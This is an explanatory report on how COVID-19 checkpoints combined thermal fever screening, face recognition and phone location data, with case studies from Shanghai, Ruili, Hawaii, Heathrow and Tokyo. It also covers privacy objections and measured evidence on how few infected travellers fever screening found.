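# Face recognition and phone location histories in COVID-19 crowd screening: privacy, retention and on-device storage

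## What was combined at pandemic checkpoints, and where?

COVID-19, a respiratory disease that doctors in Wuhan, China, first recognised at the end of 2019, became a pandemic in 2020. It spread easily wherever people gathered, so governments, airports, employers and the owners of shops, offices and stadiums began to check people at the door. Most checked for fever, a common symptom that an infrared device can look for in a second or two without touching anyone. Airports in China, Japan, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere had already installed thermal cameras against SARS in 2002–2003 or swine flu in 2009 and were still using them, according to *Thermal Imaging as Pandemic Exit Strategy*, a survey by Schaller, Zanfir-Fortuna and Hendricks-Sturrup for the Future of Privacy Forum.

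Some operators then combined the temperature check with face recognition, phone location history, or both. Chinese cities went furthest, with gates that could check a person's temperature, face and phone code in a single stop. Airports in Thailand and Hawaii and the organisers of the Tokyo Olympics also combined some of these checks. Each check collects a different kind of personal data, and much of the legal and ethical argument is about what an operator can do once it connects these data.

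### Temperature, face and whereabouts

Fever screening means measuring many people's temperature at an entrance to pick out those who may be ill. The operator can use a handheld thermometer or a thermal camera, which estimates skin temperature from infrared radiation at a distance. Skin temperature only approximates core body temperature, and it changes with the surroundings. FLIR, one of the largest makers of these cameras, therefore offers a mode that compares people with each other. The operator measures ten people at random, takes the average, and sets the alarm between 1°C and 3°C above it. FLIR acknowledges that the camera cannot replace a clinical thermometer, so anyone who sets off the alarm needs a second reading.

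A temperature scan gives a reading for each person who passes but does not identify them. It also does not test for the virus, since many infected people never run a fever and many people with a fever have something else.

"Face recognition" is used loosely for several operations that reveal quite different amounts about a person. Face detection finds a face in an image without establishing whose it is. Face verification compares a face with one record to check whether people are who they claim to be, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with their passport photo. Face identification searches a database for the person a face belongs to, who need not claim an identity or even know about the search.

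In *Advanced Access Control System with Face Recognition Technology*, Nagamine, Imaizumi and Kobashi, engineers who worked on the entrance system for the Tokyo Olympics, describe how face recognition works. The software first finds the part of an image that looks like a face and crops it. Detection ends there, before the software locates feature points on the face and turns them into a string of numbers called a face template. To compare two templates, the software computes a similarity score between 0 and 1 and accepts a match if the score passes a set threshold. Verification compares a template with a single record, while identification compares it with everyone in the database.

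Many "face" fever cameras also only detected and cropped faces, without identifying anyone. Thermal cameras use face detection to distinguish foreheads from other warm objects. Kritikos (2020), in *What if AI could improve thermal imaging, to help fight coronavirus?*, a note for the European Parliament, describes software doing this, including on people in masks and glasses. Sellers and reporters often called it facial recognition. For example, IEEE Spectrum's *This Temperature-Screening System for COVID-19 Can Check Up to 9 People* describes µTherm-FaceSense, a Thai fever camera, as having "facial recognition". Sarun Sumriddetchkajorn, one of its developers, explained in the article that it "looks for all faces in its field of view" and takes the temperature of each. The process requires no database or names, and the machine beeps and shows the reading in red if a face reaches a threshold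 such as 37.5°C.

Other products did link the temperature reading to door control. In May 2020 the Malaysian health ministry's technology assessors reviewed one such type of terminal in MaHTAS's *Face Recognition Temperature Measurement Terminal* (2020). The terminal reads forehead temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 metres away, with a stated accuracy of 0.3°C to 0.5°C, and controls access to a building.

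A location history is a time-stamped record of where a phone or its owner has been. It can come from satellite positioning, the masts a phone connects to, Wi-Fi, codes that people scan on entering a venue, or asking people directly. In the Chinese province of Hainan, the health committee used household surveys and telephone calls to collect data for its database of residents' movements, according to *The application framework of big data technology*. Authorities wanted such records for contact tracing, which means finding the people whom an infected person may have infected. South Korea's health authorities used phone positions, card payments and surveillance video together, as Klug and Yamaguchi (2021) noted in *Japan's Olympic security balancing act leaves few satisfied*.

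If a woman with a temperature of 38.5°C walks into a railway station, a guard with only a thermal camera can stop her if he is quick, but can't identify her once she is in the crowd. With face identification, the operator may have her name and can look for her the next day. With a location history, health officials can see where she went yesterday and whom they should warn. A gate that can look up her identity and recent travel can also refuse her entry when her temperature is normal, because she has just come from a city with an outbreak. The Chinese gates worked more like this last case.

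*Novel COVID-19 Detection and Diagnosis System Using IoT Based Smart Helmet* (Mohammed, Syamsudin and colleagues, 2020) proposed combining thermal screening, facial recognition and location data in a helmet worn by the screening officer. A thermal camera scans the crowd. When it finds a hot face, an ordinary camera photographs it, a GPS unit adds the coordinates, and all of this is sent to a health officer's phone. The officer would then consult Google Location History to see where the person had been. According to the summary, the helmet uses facial recognition to display a pedestrian's personal information, but the method described is a standard face detector, which cannot supply a name. Google ties each location history to a named user's account, so the helmet as described has no way to find the person's history. The evidence for the design is a basic prototype and a circuit simulation,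 with no trial on a crowd.

### Why officials and sellers wanted the parts together

Officials mostly gave practical reasons. The OECD public-sector innovation observatory's *China uses heat sensing technology and AI to identify feverish people* argues for the simplest version on the grounds that machines can pick feverish people out of a crowd in real time and reduce medical staff's contact with the public. Hawaii's reason was staffing. According to the Hawaii Department of Transportation's *HDOT and Team NEC Complete Phase III of Airport Thermal Screening Project* (2021), cameras let a single employee watch several gates from a control room, while the state would otherwise have had to post employees at each gate for every arriving flight to take temperatures one by one.

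Housing compounds combined these checks as much to manage entry as to control disease. Ding reported in *Smart access trial at city neighborhoods* that some Shanghai compounds were testing gates with the city's health code and face recognition. One of them, in the Bansongyuan neighbourhood, had added temperature sensors, so one entrance combined all three. The property manager, Zhu Shiqi, pointed to a problem older than the pandemic: guards had trouble remembering every resident and temporary visitor.

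Chinese cities used a health code, a coloured code on a phone, to show a person's assessed infection risk, but the code did not prove that the person holding the phone was its owner. Shanghai's big data centre received the job of designing the city's code on 16 February 2020. At the first design meeting, somebody proposed adding a portrait so that a checker could match the code to its holder. Others worried that the photographs would take up so much traffic and storage that the service might slow down or fail. The engineer Fang Haibin described the meeting in 新民网's *“铆牢”86个密接者仅36小时* (2020), a report by the Shanghai news outlet Xinmin. Two years later the Chinese press gave another motive for officials to use face recognition, which Ma mentions in *Digital sentries were sent to curb Covid-19*. Elderly people found the phone codes difficult, and a gate that reads a face or an identity card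 spares them the phone.

Firms such as SenseTime, Dahua and Hikvision, which already made face recognition and surveillance systems, stood to gain from entrance gates that did more than take a temperature. Biometric Update's *Hot market seen for biometrics and temperature scanning after Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast by the brokerage Everbright Securities that Chinese venues might take up to 2 million entrance devices within weeks, at 2,000 to 10,000 yuan each, in a market worth 50 billion yuan. At those prices, 2 million devices would come to only 4 to 20 billion yuan, so the market estimate must assume many more devices or substantial related business.

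In Britain, the selling point of thermal cameras was reassurance. *Airports face backlash over thermal surveillance cameras*, a statement against the devices by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, quotes Heathrow Airport on the "passenger confidence" that screening would bring. It also quotes SCC, Bournemouth Airport's supplier, as suggesting that airlines using its scanner need not leave seats empty for distancing.

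### One entry at a Shanghai digital sentinel

When Shanghai began lifting its two-month lockdown on 1 June 2022, places including schools, parks, office buildings and residential compounds were to turn away anyone who did not scan at the entrance, according to SCMP's *Coronavirus*, a news report on the city's 23 May briefing. Managers could put up a venue code, a printed square that visitors scanned with their own phones, or install a digital sentinel, an entrance device that in its fullest form combined a thermometer with health-code, identity-card and face checks. 上海市普陀区人民政府办公室's *关于加快“场所码”“数字哨兵”部署全力助推复工复产和社会面动态清零的通知* (2022), a notice to Putuo district's offices and neighbourhoods, made one or the other a condition of reopening and called for complete coverage of public places.

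The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Guidelines for Use of “Venue Code” and “Digital Sentinel”* (2022), issued on 27 May, describe how a visitor checks in with a Digital Sentinel machine. The visitor opens a health code in the city's Suishenban app, or in its mini-program inside WeChat or Alipay, and holds it to the machine. An identity card also works, except on some older models. The machine may be handheld, mounted on a wall, standing on the floor or a desk, or part of a walk-through channel. It verifies the visitor's health status using real-time data from a back-end system, shows the result on its screen and announces it aloud. The system also registers the visit automatically.

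So the sentinel has very little information of its own. It reads an identifier, looks up the person in a central system and displays the result. The city did not specify in the guide which details of a visit the system stored, but it did list what the venue code displayed on the visitor's phone: the colour of the health code, the name and address of the venue, and the time and result of the latest nucleic acid test for the virus. A contact tracer would need at least a name, a place and a time from the record.

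The city's instructions to visitors include neither a thermometer nor a face check at the door. Four days earlier, however, Zhu Junwei, vice-director of the city's big data centre, had told reporters, as Ma reports, that the devices combined a thermometer, health-code reading, facial recognition, identity-card information and door access. The two accounts are compatible because Zhu was listing what the machines could contain, while the guide sets out what visitors must do. Putuo recommended machines with identity-card and face functions for food markets and handheld ones for vehicle gates, so the models must have differed. China Daily's *Smart pandemic control solutions unveiled at cultural and tourism venues* (2022) describes a machine for the city's museums, libraries and hotels that handled the health code, identity card and temperature, but does not list face recognition among its functions.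 Biometric Update's expectation that the devices would "primarily employ facial recognition" looks too strong for Shanghai, where reading the code and the card was standard and face recognition was optional.

The app did use faces earlier, at registration. The city warned foreign nationals that face authentication would not work for them because it had no source data to compare their faces with. They had to submit a passport, which staff took a working day to review, or link a Chinese bank card. The warning implies that other residents could verify their identity in the app by face before they reached a gate.

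### How far location data fed the health code

A gate that reads the health code uses location history only to the extent that the code does, and that extent changed over time. Health codes spread from Hangzhou in early 2020, and TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020) describes a patchwork of local systems, with cities and even districts running their own. Shanghai's is the best documented in this report.

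Early on, the code's colours depended heavily on where a person had been. In a Q&A of 8 March 2020, 新民网 (2020) explained that the city computed the colours by applying rules and a data model to records from the health, police and telecommunications authorities. Yellow meant that a person had arrived from a key region less than 14 days before. Red meant a confirmed case still in hospital, a suspected case, or someone still under medical management. Green meant that nothing was wrong. Ding adds that the code established where people had been from their phones' roaming data, the record of networks a phone has used away from home. Such data can place someone in a city or province, but not at a particular restaurant table.

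By 2022 the colour of a Shanghai health code also depended on many other kinds of data. From 11 June that year, according to 新民网's *7天不做核酸，“随申码”赋黄码* (2022), anyone without a nucleic acid test in the past seven days got a yellow code, which changed back within 24 hours of giving a sample. Someone who had stayed at home could therefore get a yellow code. The September rules in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022) combined several kinds of data. Red covered people who tested positive, their close contacts and the contacts of those contacts, travellers from abroad in quarantine, and people from high-risk regions. Yellow covered people who had missed tests, discharged patients still in home quarantine, and risky groups that officials found through "inter-provincial data research", which probably means travel data, though the city did not explain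 the phrase.

Peterson (2020), in *Designing Alternatives to China’s Repressive Surveillance State*, reports that Alipay's health code, which 700 million people used, drew on the identity numbers, home addresses and personal contacts that users entered. Peterson also reports that an analysis of its source code found it sharing data with the Ministry of Public Security.

Location was only one of several inputs to the health code, and a coarse one, so a red or yellow code should not be read as a location record. But the gates produced much finer location data than they received, because each scan placed an identified person at a specific door at a specific time. SCMP's *The colour-coded Covid app that’s become part of life in China* names the health code as the main source of the data the authorities used to track people's movements.

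### Which places joined which parts

Of the seven checkpoints in the table, four combined two components, Heathrow had one, and only Ruili and the best-equipped of Shanghai's sentinels had all three.

| Checkpoint | Temperature | Face | Whereabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don Mueang airport, Bangkok, from February 2020 | Camera at the border desk | Face and fingerprints, inside an identification system | None |
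| Heathrow Terminal 2, London, May 2020 | Thermal camera | No recognition; the airport logged age group, gender and clothing | None |
| Hawaii's five main airports, 2020–2021 | Thermal cameras at arrival gates | Picture of feverish passengers only | None |
| Ruili, China, July 2021 | Cameras | Face scan at each entrance | Health code and tracking of entries |
| Tokyo Olympics and Paralympics, 2021 | None in the face device | Verification against a pass | Phone GPS, after an infection or a breach of rules |
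| Shanghai digital sentinels, 2022 | Some models | Some models | Health code and a record of visits |
| Shijingshan, Beijing, 2022 | None reported | Face scan brings up health records | Health code |

Thailand's combined checkpoint was the earliest. On 12 February 2020 its immigration police showed reporters a fever camera inside the desks that already recorded travellers' faces and fingerprints. DERMALOG (2020), the German supplier, argued that a border desk is the right place for such a camera because travellers stop there one at a time. The company had a commercial interest, but the argument is sound, since the US Food and Drug Administration also wanted thermal cameras to measure one person at a time. The identity system was about nine months older than the fever check and had nothing to do with health. Biometric Update's *Dermalog biometrics improve border security in Thailand* reports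 that it had processed about 49 million people since May 2019 and flagged over 4,300 who were on a national blacklist, using one-to-many matching, at least for fingerprints. Travellers found to have a fever at the desk were already identified by name and passport number and recorded in a police database.

Cameras at the arrival gates of Hawaii's airports measured the temperature of everyone who got off the plane. The system took a picture only of passengers who read 100.4°F (38°C) or higher. Staff at a control room further along used the picture to spot the passenger and pull them aside, without needing to know who they were. They repeated the measurement by hand and, if it held up, sent the passenger for medical screening with the option of a COVID-19 test. The Hawaii Department of Transportation promised not to connect images to names, to share them with no outside agency, and to delete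 them within 30 minutes. It called the system "facial imaging". The trade press, including Butcher (2020) in a report on the contract, called it facial recognition, though the department's description does not mention a database of known people. When the state chose its supplier, the governor, David Ige, conceded that screening "won't catch every infected" passenger (Hawaii Department of Transportation, *HDOT selects passenger screening technology provider for Hawaii’s airports*, 2020).

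Heathrow's trial in the immigration hall of Terminal 2 did not use face recognition either, but it recorded more than temperature. Citing the airport's website, Big Brother Watch reports that Heathrow logged each passenger's estimated age group, gender, walking speed and clothing, along with anything else that might explain a high reading, such as "passenger was carrying a cup of tea". These details help engineers tell false alarms from real ones, but they would also help someone find the same passenger on another camera. Heathrow said it was considering "facial recognition thermal screening technology" as a later step.

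Ruili, a city of more than 267,000 people on China's border with Myanmar, announced its system in July 2021, during its fourth outbreak. According to Sixth Tone's *To Halt COVID-19, Chinese Border City Turns to Facial Recognition*, officials linked each person to facial data and a unique code, and installed cameras, door locks and barriers at transport hubs, housing compounds, produce markets and supermarkets. Everyone had to scan both their code and their face to pass. The city's slogan was "one database, one code, one platform". Biometric Update's *China fights COVID with one database, code and platform* adds that the cameras also monitored body temperature, which would make Ruili's combination the fullest of the seven.

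The news agency AFP, in Gulf News' *COVID-19*, called Ruili's system the first publicly reported use of face recognition to track people's movements and health status. But Peterson had already described apartment buildings in October 2020 whose face-recognition gates opened only to holders of a green code, so Ruili was new in putting a whole city on one platform. The system may also have had a gap, because nearly half of the week's new cases were Myanmar nationals and it was unclear whether the database included them.

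Ma reports that 294 residential complexes in Shijingshan, a district of Beijing, combined face recognition with the city's health code in the devices at their gates. A face scan brought up the resident's code, test results and vaccination record, so residents did not need to show a phone. In Ruili, a person presented both a code and a face, so the machine could have verified that the two matched. In Shijingshan, a resident presented only a face, so the gate had to identify them by searching for a match among the people it had on file.

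The Tokyo Games were unusual because the two systems ran side by side for different reasons. Organisers had been planning the face gates as a security measure since 2016. Athletes, staff and journalists touched an accreditation card to a reader, and the device compared their face with the one on record for that card. Organisers registered about 730,000 people across the two Games and made about 3.9 million checks. Nagamine and colleagues describe a camera, a motion sensor, a card reader and a screen in the device, but no thermometer.

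Location tracking was the health measure. Visitors had to install a health-reporting app and a Bluetooth contact-tracing app, and to agree that organisers could use their phones' GPS after an infection or a breach of the rules. "We are not going to monitor the behavior at all times," the organising committee's chief executive, Toshiro Muto, said in Klug and Yamaguchi's report. The committee's president had announced in June that GPS would track the foreign press and that reporters who refused would lose their passes. The International Federation of Journalists, in its piece *Japan*, accused the organisers of a "complete disregard for privacy". Neither the engineers nor the reporters describe anyone matching the gate records with the phone positions, though the same organisers were responsible for both.

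Beyond these seven, the systems in Schaller and colleagues' survey varied by region. In China, operators paired thermal cameras with face recognition in the Wuhan metro, at Beijing railway stations, at office entrances and in glasses that police wore on patrol in Zhejiang province. Dubai's police had helmets that combined the two. Elsewhere, employers such as the Brazilian mining company Vale generally bought thermal cameras without face recognition, and most American firms that screened their workers used handheld thermometers. The face recognition systems used to trace contacts in Bucheon and police quarantine in Moscow and Poland were separate from crowd screening.

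### The terms of the dispute, and the first objections

The retention period is how long an operator keeps personal data before deleting them; in Hawaii it was 30 minutes. Purpose limitation means that an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. China had a version of this rule early on. Peterson cites a February 2020 notice in which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, barred other uses of data collected for epidemic control, and barred disclosure without consent. Technical rules could come much later. Shanghai's market regulator commissioned a data-security standard for venue codes and digital sentinels on 6 June 2022, when the machines were already installed at entrances (上海市市场监督管理局, *关于下达2022年度第二批上海市地方标准制修订项目计划的通知*, 2022).

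On-device storage means keeping data on a local device instead of a central server, but that device may be the person's own phone or the operator's checkpoint machine. Tokyo's gates deleted a face template from the checkpoint machine after a match or after four seconds, while the templates people had registered beforehand stayed on a server.

Courts and regulators use the proportionality test to decide whether an intrusion is acceptable. The measure must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, it must work, and it must be the least intrusive effective option. Its benefit must also outweigh the harm to people's rights. A measure must meet all of these requirements, so much of the argument about fever cameras has been about whether they find infected people at all.

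Civil liberties groups were making versions of these points by May 2020. The most careful paper was the American Civil Liberties Union's *Temperature Screening and Civil Liberties During an Epidemic* (Stanley, 2020). Stanley did not consider a remote temperature check "an enormous invasion of privacy" in most circumstances, provided that nobody kept individual records, and accepted that health officials might reasonably want such checks in some places. Stanley objected to cameras that work from a distance, arguing that they were the least accurate way of finding a fever and could measure people without their knowledge. Similar cameras might soon read heart and breathing rates too. Stanley wanted people to have the right to walk away from a checkpoint, and an alternative for anyone it shut out of an essential service.

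Big Brother Watch wrote to Heathrow, Bournemouth Airport and Amazon's British arm asking them to stop, and its director, Silkie Carlo, called the airport cameras "security theatre". Its legal concern was that if a high reading led to quarantine or a missed flight, an experimental machine would in effect be making a serious decision about somebody. It called Heathrow's idea of adding face recognition "highly likely to be unlawful".

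In *Infrared temperature screening*, Privacy International, another British group, called face recognition in fever cameras "intrusive, unnecessary and disproportionate". It pointed out that a temperature counts as health data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives health and biometric data extra protection. It argued that asking for consent would not justify such a system, because a worker who might lose pay or a passenger who might miss a flight is hardly free to refuse.

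Neither British group could cite a combined system in Britain when it wrote, and Heathrow's was only a proposal, so their case was partly a prediction. So was Stanley's strongest argument, which was about what would remain in use after the emergency. Stanley argued that people will stop using ear thermometers when the danger passes, because they are slow and mildly unpleasant, but that a camera nobody notices can stay on the wall and be used for other purposes, such as security screening. One manufacturer whom Stanley quotes expected demand to last "far longer than most people think". By July 2023, Shanghai's health code was also being used for hospitals, transport and tourism, and the city was considering it for hospital queues and registration at internet cafés, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai upgrades standards of city-level QR codes* (2023).

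## How many infected people did fever screening find?

Fever screening found very few infected people wherever somebody kept count. Most airports that compared the travellers they stopped with the cases found later had caught fewer than one in ten infected travellers. Taiwan caught about one in three. Poor cameras explain only part of this. Screening finds an infected person only if that person has a fever at that moment and the device detects it, and both conditions often fail. The Australian NHMRC's *NCHRAC Advice 13 On thermal scanners* (2023) assesses how accurately the scanners measure separately from whether scanning improves health.

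### Reading a fever off a face

Skin temperature is only a rough guide to core temperature, and some areas of skin reflect it better than others. The standard place to measure is the inner corner of the eye, where the skin is thin and a branch of the internal carotid artery brings warm blood close to the surface. The forehead has a weaker blood supply, and moving air and sweat easily cool it.

Zhou, Ghassemi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested fever screening under near-ideal conditions in *Clinical evaluation of fever-screening thermography* (2020). They recruited 596 adults at a University of Maryland health centre. Each person waited indoors for 15 minutes, took off any glasses, cleared the hair from their forehead and sat 60 to 80 centimetres from two thermal cameras. A blackbody, a plate kept at a known temperature, appeared in every picture beside the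 face. If the camera read the 35°C plate as 34.6°C, the software added 0.4°C to the whole image. The researchers also took each person's temperature under the tongue and found that 47 people had a fever, defined as 37.5°C or more.

They scored 17 ways of measuring facial temperature by the chance that a randomly chosen person with a fever would measure hotter than a randomly chosen person without one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The hottest point on the forehead scored 0.86 to 0.87, and the area around the inner eye corners scored 0.95. The hottest point anywhere on the face scored 0.95 to 0.97, and in three out of five images that point was at an inner eye corner.

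Sensitivity is the share of feverish people who set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of people without a fever who don't. Using the hottest point on the face, one camera had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 94%, and the other had 94% and 89%. Zhou and colleagues say these results are probably a best case. Two other details support that view. About 94% of the participants were 30 or younger, and the researchers chose the alarm setting afterward, using the same people on whom they reported the accuracy.

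Few checkpoints can offer such conditions. The warm patch at the eye corner is only millimetres across, so from far away a single pixel covers both the patch and the cooler skin around it, and the reading falls between their temperatures. *An Overview of Thermal Infrared Imaging-Based Screenings during Pandemic Emergencies* (Perpetuini, Filippini and colleagues, 2021) cites measurements that put the best distance at 80 to 120 centimetres, with the camera square to the face. A camera that looks down on a moving crowd cannot maintain that distance and angle. At one South Korean airport, screeners found six feverish travellers among more than 350,000, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the camera's wide view was partly responsible for the low count.

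Heat and cold change skin temperature without changing core body temperature. On Kitadaito, a small island in the Japanese prefecture of Okinawa, passengers walk outdoors from the plane to the terminal. The thermal camera there flagged 2.2% of arrivals, compared with about 0.01% at Naha, the prefecture's main airport. In *Assessment of fever screening at airports in detecting domestic passengers*, Takayama, Xu and colleagues (2024) think the walk in the heat had probably warmed people's skin. Cold can hide a fever by cooling the skin. Perpetuini and colleagues describe a study that found forehead readings unsuitable at a building entrance when it was cold outside.

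Camera readings also drift, and the blackbody helps correct for this. In the steady conditions of the Maryland clinic it improved the scores by only 1% to 4%, but Zhou and colleagues expected it to matter more where room temperature varies. Without correction, the errors can be larger than the rise in temperature from a fever. IEEE Spectrum's *Infrared Fever Detectors Used for COVID-19 Aren’t As Accurate As You Think* gives the typical accuracy of a thermal camera as plus or minus 2°C, while fever detection needs at least plus or minus 0.5°C.

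*Clinical Use of Infrared Thermography* (Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski, 2026) puts the sensitivity of thermal cameras for fever at roughly 60% to 90% across studies. The review did not search the literature systematically, so this range is approximate. It also reports that many large screening programmes at airports and public venues had no standard procedure, calibration or validated alarm threshold. Sensitivity can be lower at real airports. At Narita, near Tokyo, it was between 51% and 70% during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, according to Perpetuini and colleagues.

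### What the new devices did with a hot face

To avoid a shortage, the FDA announced in April 2020 that it would not object to the sale of thermal cameras that had not gone through its usual review, provided they created no undue risk. More than 200 companies were soon selling fever-screening devices, and most of the companies were new to the business.

Staff of IPVM, a publication that tests surveillance equipment and is funded by membership fees, tested seven of the new devices in a laboratory and published the results in 2021. They cut a hole in the forehead of a printed paper face, placed a heated plate behind it and raised the plate's temperature from 35°C to 40°C in 0.25°C steps. Two devices that had passed FDA review measured the plate's temperature to within 0.2°C. The seven new ones read too high when the plate was cool and too low when it was hot. A plate at 37°C represents the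 skin of someone with a core temperature of about 38°C, but the new devices could show 36.7°C or 36.8°C, a healthy reading. One model showed a near-normal temperature almost regardless of the plate's temperature.

A device may reasonably estimate body temperature by adding to the skin temperature it measures, but these devices subtracted in the fever range. IPVM tested only one unit of each model, on paper, in air more humid than the FDA recommends. The two approved devices worked in the same air, though, so humidity is a poor explanation for the others' readings. IEEE Spectrum describes one way sellers produced such readings, which was to average the measurement with a normal 37°C. That would turn a fever of 38.6°C into 37.8°C, below the 38°C limit that many checkpoints used.

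Adams, Bucknall and Kouzani (2021), in *An initial study on the agreement of body temperatures*, tested three camera systems on people entering a building at Deakin University in Australia. Seventy-one people took part in 107 sessions over five days in August 2020. In each session, a masked participant faced every camera twice and then used an oral thermometer. The correlation between camera and thermometer readings was 0.33, 0.41 and 0.49 for the three systems, where 0 means the readings are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. Two camera readings of the same person taken half a minute apart sometimes differed by more than half a degree.

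The weakest correlation came from the system with the most ambitious advertising, which its maker said could measure up to 30 people at once while recognising their faces. It was also the only one of the three whose average reading was higher than the oral thermometer's, although facial skin should be cooler than the mouth. Adams and colleagues suspected that a correction algorithm moved readings into an acceptable range. IPVM points out in *Nature Scientific Study Of Fever Cameras Confirms Accuracy Problems And 'Correction Algorithm'* that this system's readings stayed about 0.9°C below the fever limit whatever the thermometer showed, much as in IPVM's own test with the plate.

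None of the Deakin participants had a fever, because the university did not admit people with symptoms. The test therefore couldn't measure how many fevers the systems would have missed, and the narrow range of healthy temperatures lowers any correlation. When the researchers pointed the second system at two blackbodies, it read their temperatures correctly to within 0.1°C. That camera measured heat well, so the problem was the loose connection between a person's face temperature and their core temperature.

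The second reading after a camera alarm, usually taken with a handheld thermometer, can't catch a fever the camera missed, and it can dismiss one the camera found. In *Clinical evaluation of non-contact infrared thermometers* (2021), another FDA team, Sullivan, Rinaldi and colleagues, tested ten units each of six forehead models on 1,113 adults. The best model detected 69% of those at 38°C or above, and the worst detected none. Specificity was 97% or higher for all six, so the thermometers were far more likely to miss a fever than to flag someone without one.

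### Infected people without a fever

Even a perfect camera would have missed most infected travellers, because it can only find people who are hot when they walk past. Early clinical reports make screening look more effective than it was. Zhou and colleagues cite fever in 73% of patients, and Perpetuini and colleagues cite 88%. These figures cover people whose illness had come to a doctor's attention, and they count a fever on any day of the illness. NHMRC noted that the studies its committee reviewed gave only the prevalence of fever at any time during infection, not how long it lasted or when it occurred relative to the infectious period.

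Fever screening misses COVID-19 infections mainly because of timing. Symptoms take four or five days on average to appear, while a flight takes hours, so somebody who boards two days after catching the virus will usually land feeling well. People can already infect others at this stage. *Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers* (Dollard, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the amount of virus in the nose and throat is highest at or before the first symptoms. Some infected people never develop symptoms, and others take pills that lower their temperature.

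*Effectiveness of Point of Entry Health Screening Measures among Travelers* (Kakulu, Kimaro and Mpolya, 2024) reports a Chinese analysis of 1,610 people who brought the infection into China from 49 countries. On the day they entered, 19.6% had symptoms, so even a perfect check for every symptom, including fever, would have missed about four-fifths of them.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

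Suppose that 100,000 people pass a thermal camera, 100 of them are infected, and 40 of those 100 are the only people with a fever at that moment. Suppose also that the camera has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99%. All these numbers are assumptions. The accuracy is close to the 75% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity that one hospital measured, according to Perpetuini and colleagues, and 40 people with a fever is more than the Chinese figure suggests.

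| Group | People | Set off the alarm | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with a fever | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Infected, without a fever | 60 | About 1 | About 59 |
| Not infected | 99,900 | About 999 | About 98,901 |

The camera detects about 30 infected people and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 3 in 100 alarms are for an infected person. It misses about 70 other infected people. A camera with perfect sensitivity would detect only 10 of them, because the other 60 have no fever.

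Nearly all the false alarms come from healthy people, so their number barely changes when the disease becomes rarer. With 10 infected people in the crowd instead of 100, the camera finds 3 and still raises about 1,000 false alarms. The specificities of 89% and 94% from the Maryland clinic would produce between 6,000 and 11,000 false alarms. An operator who can't handle that many will set the alarm threshold higher and miss more fevers.

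A second temperature reading removes many false alarms, but only those caused by a wrong first reading. If 500 people in the queue have fevers from influenza, the second reading will confirm the fevers, and only a laboratory test can show that they don't have COVID-19.

If the gates in this example also record the name of everyone who sets off the alarm, the operator will hold about 1,000 records of uninfected people in order to record 30 infected ones. These figures assume that the face recognition makes no mistakes.

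### What the airports counted

Okinawa is a good place to test fever screening because it is a group of islands that nearly all visitors reached by air. The prefecture offered free laboratory tests and recorded where each confirmed patient lived and had travelled. At Naha airport every arriving passenger passed a thermal camera on the way out of the baggage hall. Staff asked anyone who set it off to take a reading with a non-contact thermometer at the forehead or wrist, and sent people at 37.5°C or above to a testing centre next to the airport.

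Takayama and colleagues counted 2,971,198 arrivals between 13 May 2020 and 31 March 2021. The camera flagged 572 of them. Four refused the second reading, and 10 of the remaining 568 had a fever. Over the same months, the prefecture recorded 122 COVID-19 patients who had come from elsewhere (120 visitors and 2 returning residents). The 10 people with a fever equal 8.2% of that number, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0% to 14.6%.

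The researchers treat 8.2% as a maximum for two reasons. First, the law did not require the ten feverish passengers to take a test, so their results are incomplete, and some or all of them may have had another illness. Second, the 122 patients are only those whom doctors diagnosed and reported, so the count leaves out visitors who never took a test or who fell ill after flying home.

The true share could be somewhat higher than this maximum, because some of the 120 visitors may not belong in the count. They were classed as imported cases because they lived elsewhere, but some may have caught the virus on the islands, after passing the camera uninfected, and others may have landed at one of the smaller airports. Only a great many such cases would change the conclusion, since the ten fevers may include no COVID-19 at all.

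A camera with a specificity of 99% would have flagged nearly 30,000 of the 3 million arrivals, but Naha's flagged only 572, which is suspiciously few. Ten fevers in 3 million people is also very few, because influenza, colds and stomach infections cause fevers too. If only one passenger in 10,000 had a fever from any cause, there should have been about 300. The second reading may have ruled out some real fevers, since Sullivan's team found forehead thermometers insensitive, and Perpetuini and colleagues cite a study that found wrist readings useless for setting a fever threshold.

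Takayama and colleagues' totals for Naha up to March 2022 imply only 12 alarms among some 3.9 million arrivals in the second year. People surely still travelled with fevers that year, so it seems likely that the camera was detecting hardly any of them. The installation cost about 180 million yen in its first year, or 18 million yen for each feverish passenger it found.

From 17 January to 13 September 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) manually screened travellers who had recently been in China, Iran, much of Europe or Brazil, eventually at 15 airports. Screeners looked for signs of illness, took temperatures with non-contact thermometers, and asked about symptoms and contact with COVID-19 patients. They screened 766,044 people and referred 298 for further assessment. Of these, 35 took a COVID-19 test and nine were positive, or about one in 85,000 of those screened.

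The nine cases found are an undercount, because most of the people whom screeners referred never took a test. Dollard and colleagues report that eight of the nine had told screeners they had felt feverish, while the thermometer found a fever in only five. The CDC learned of another 14 infected travellers in other ways, such as reports of sick passengers from airline staff. At its busiest the programme needed about 750 screeners. The CDC gave the Department of Homeland Security about 57 million dollars to support it, which is more than 6 million dollars for each case found, not counting the CDC's own costs.

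*COVID-19 cases reported in Colorado following screening at selected US airports* (Shaum, Harlow and colleagues, 2023) compared the names of 8,272 screened travellers bound for Colorado with the state's register of cases. Fourteen had a confirmed infection within 14 days of landing, and the screening had passed all of them. For ten, the first symptoms or the positive sample came after arrival. The other four reported that their symptoms began on the day they landed.

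Fourteen in 8,272 is about one in 590, over a hundred times the rate at which the airports found cases. Some of the fourteen may have caught the virus in Colorado, and 13 of them arrived in March 2020, when infection among travellers was unusually common there. But tests were scarce that spring, so the register must also have missed some infected travellers.

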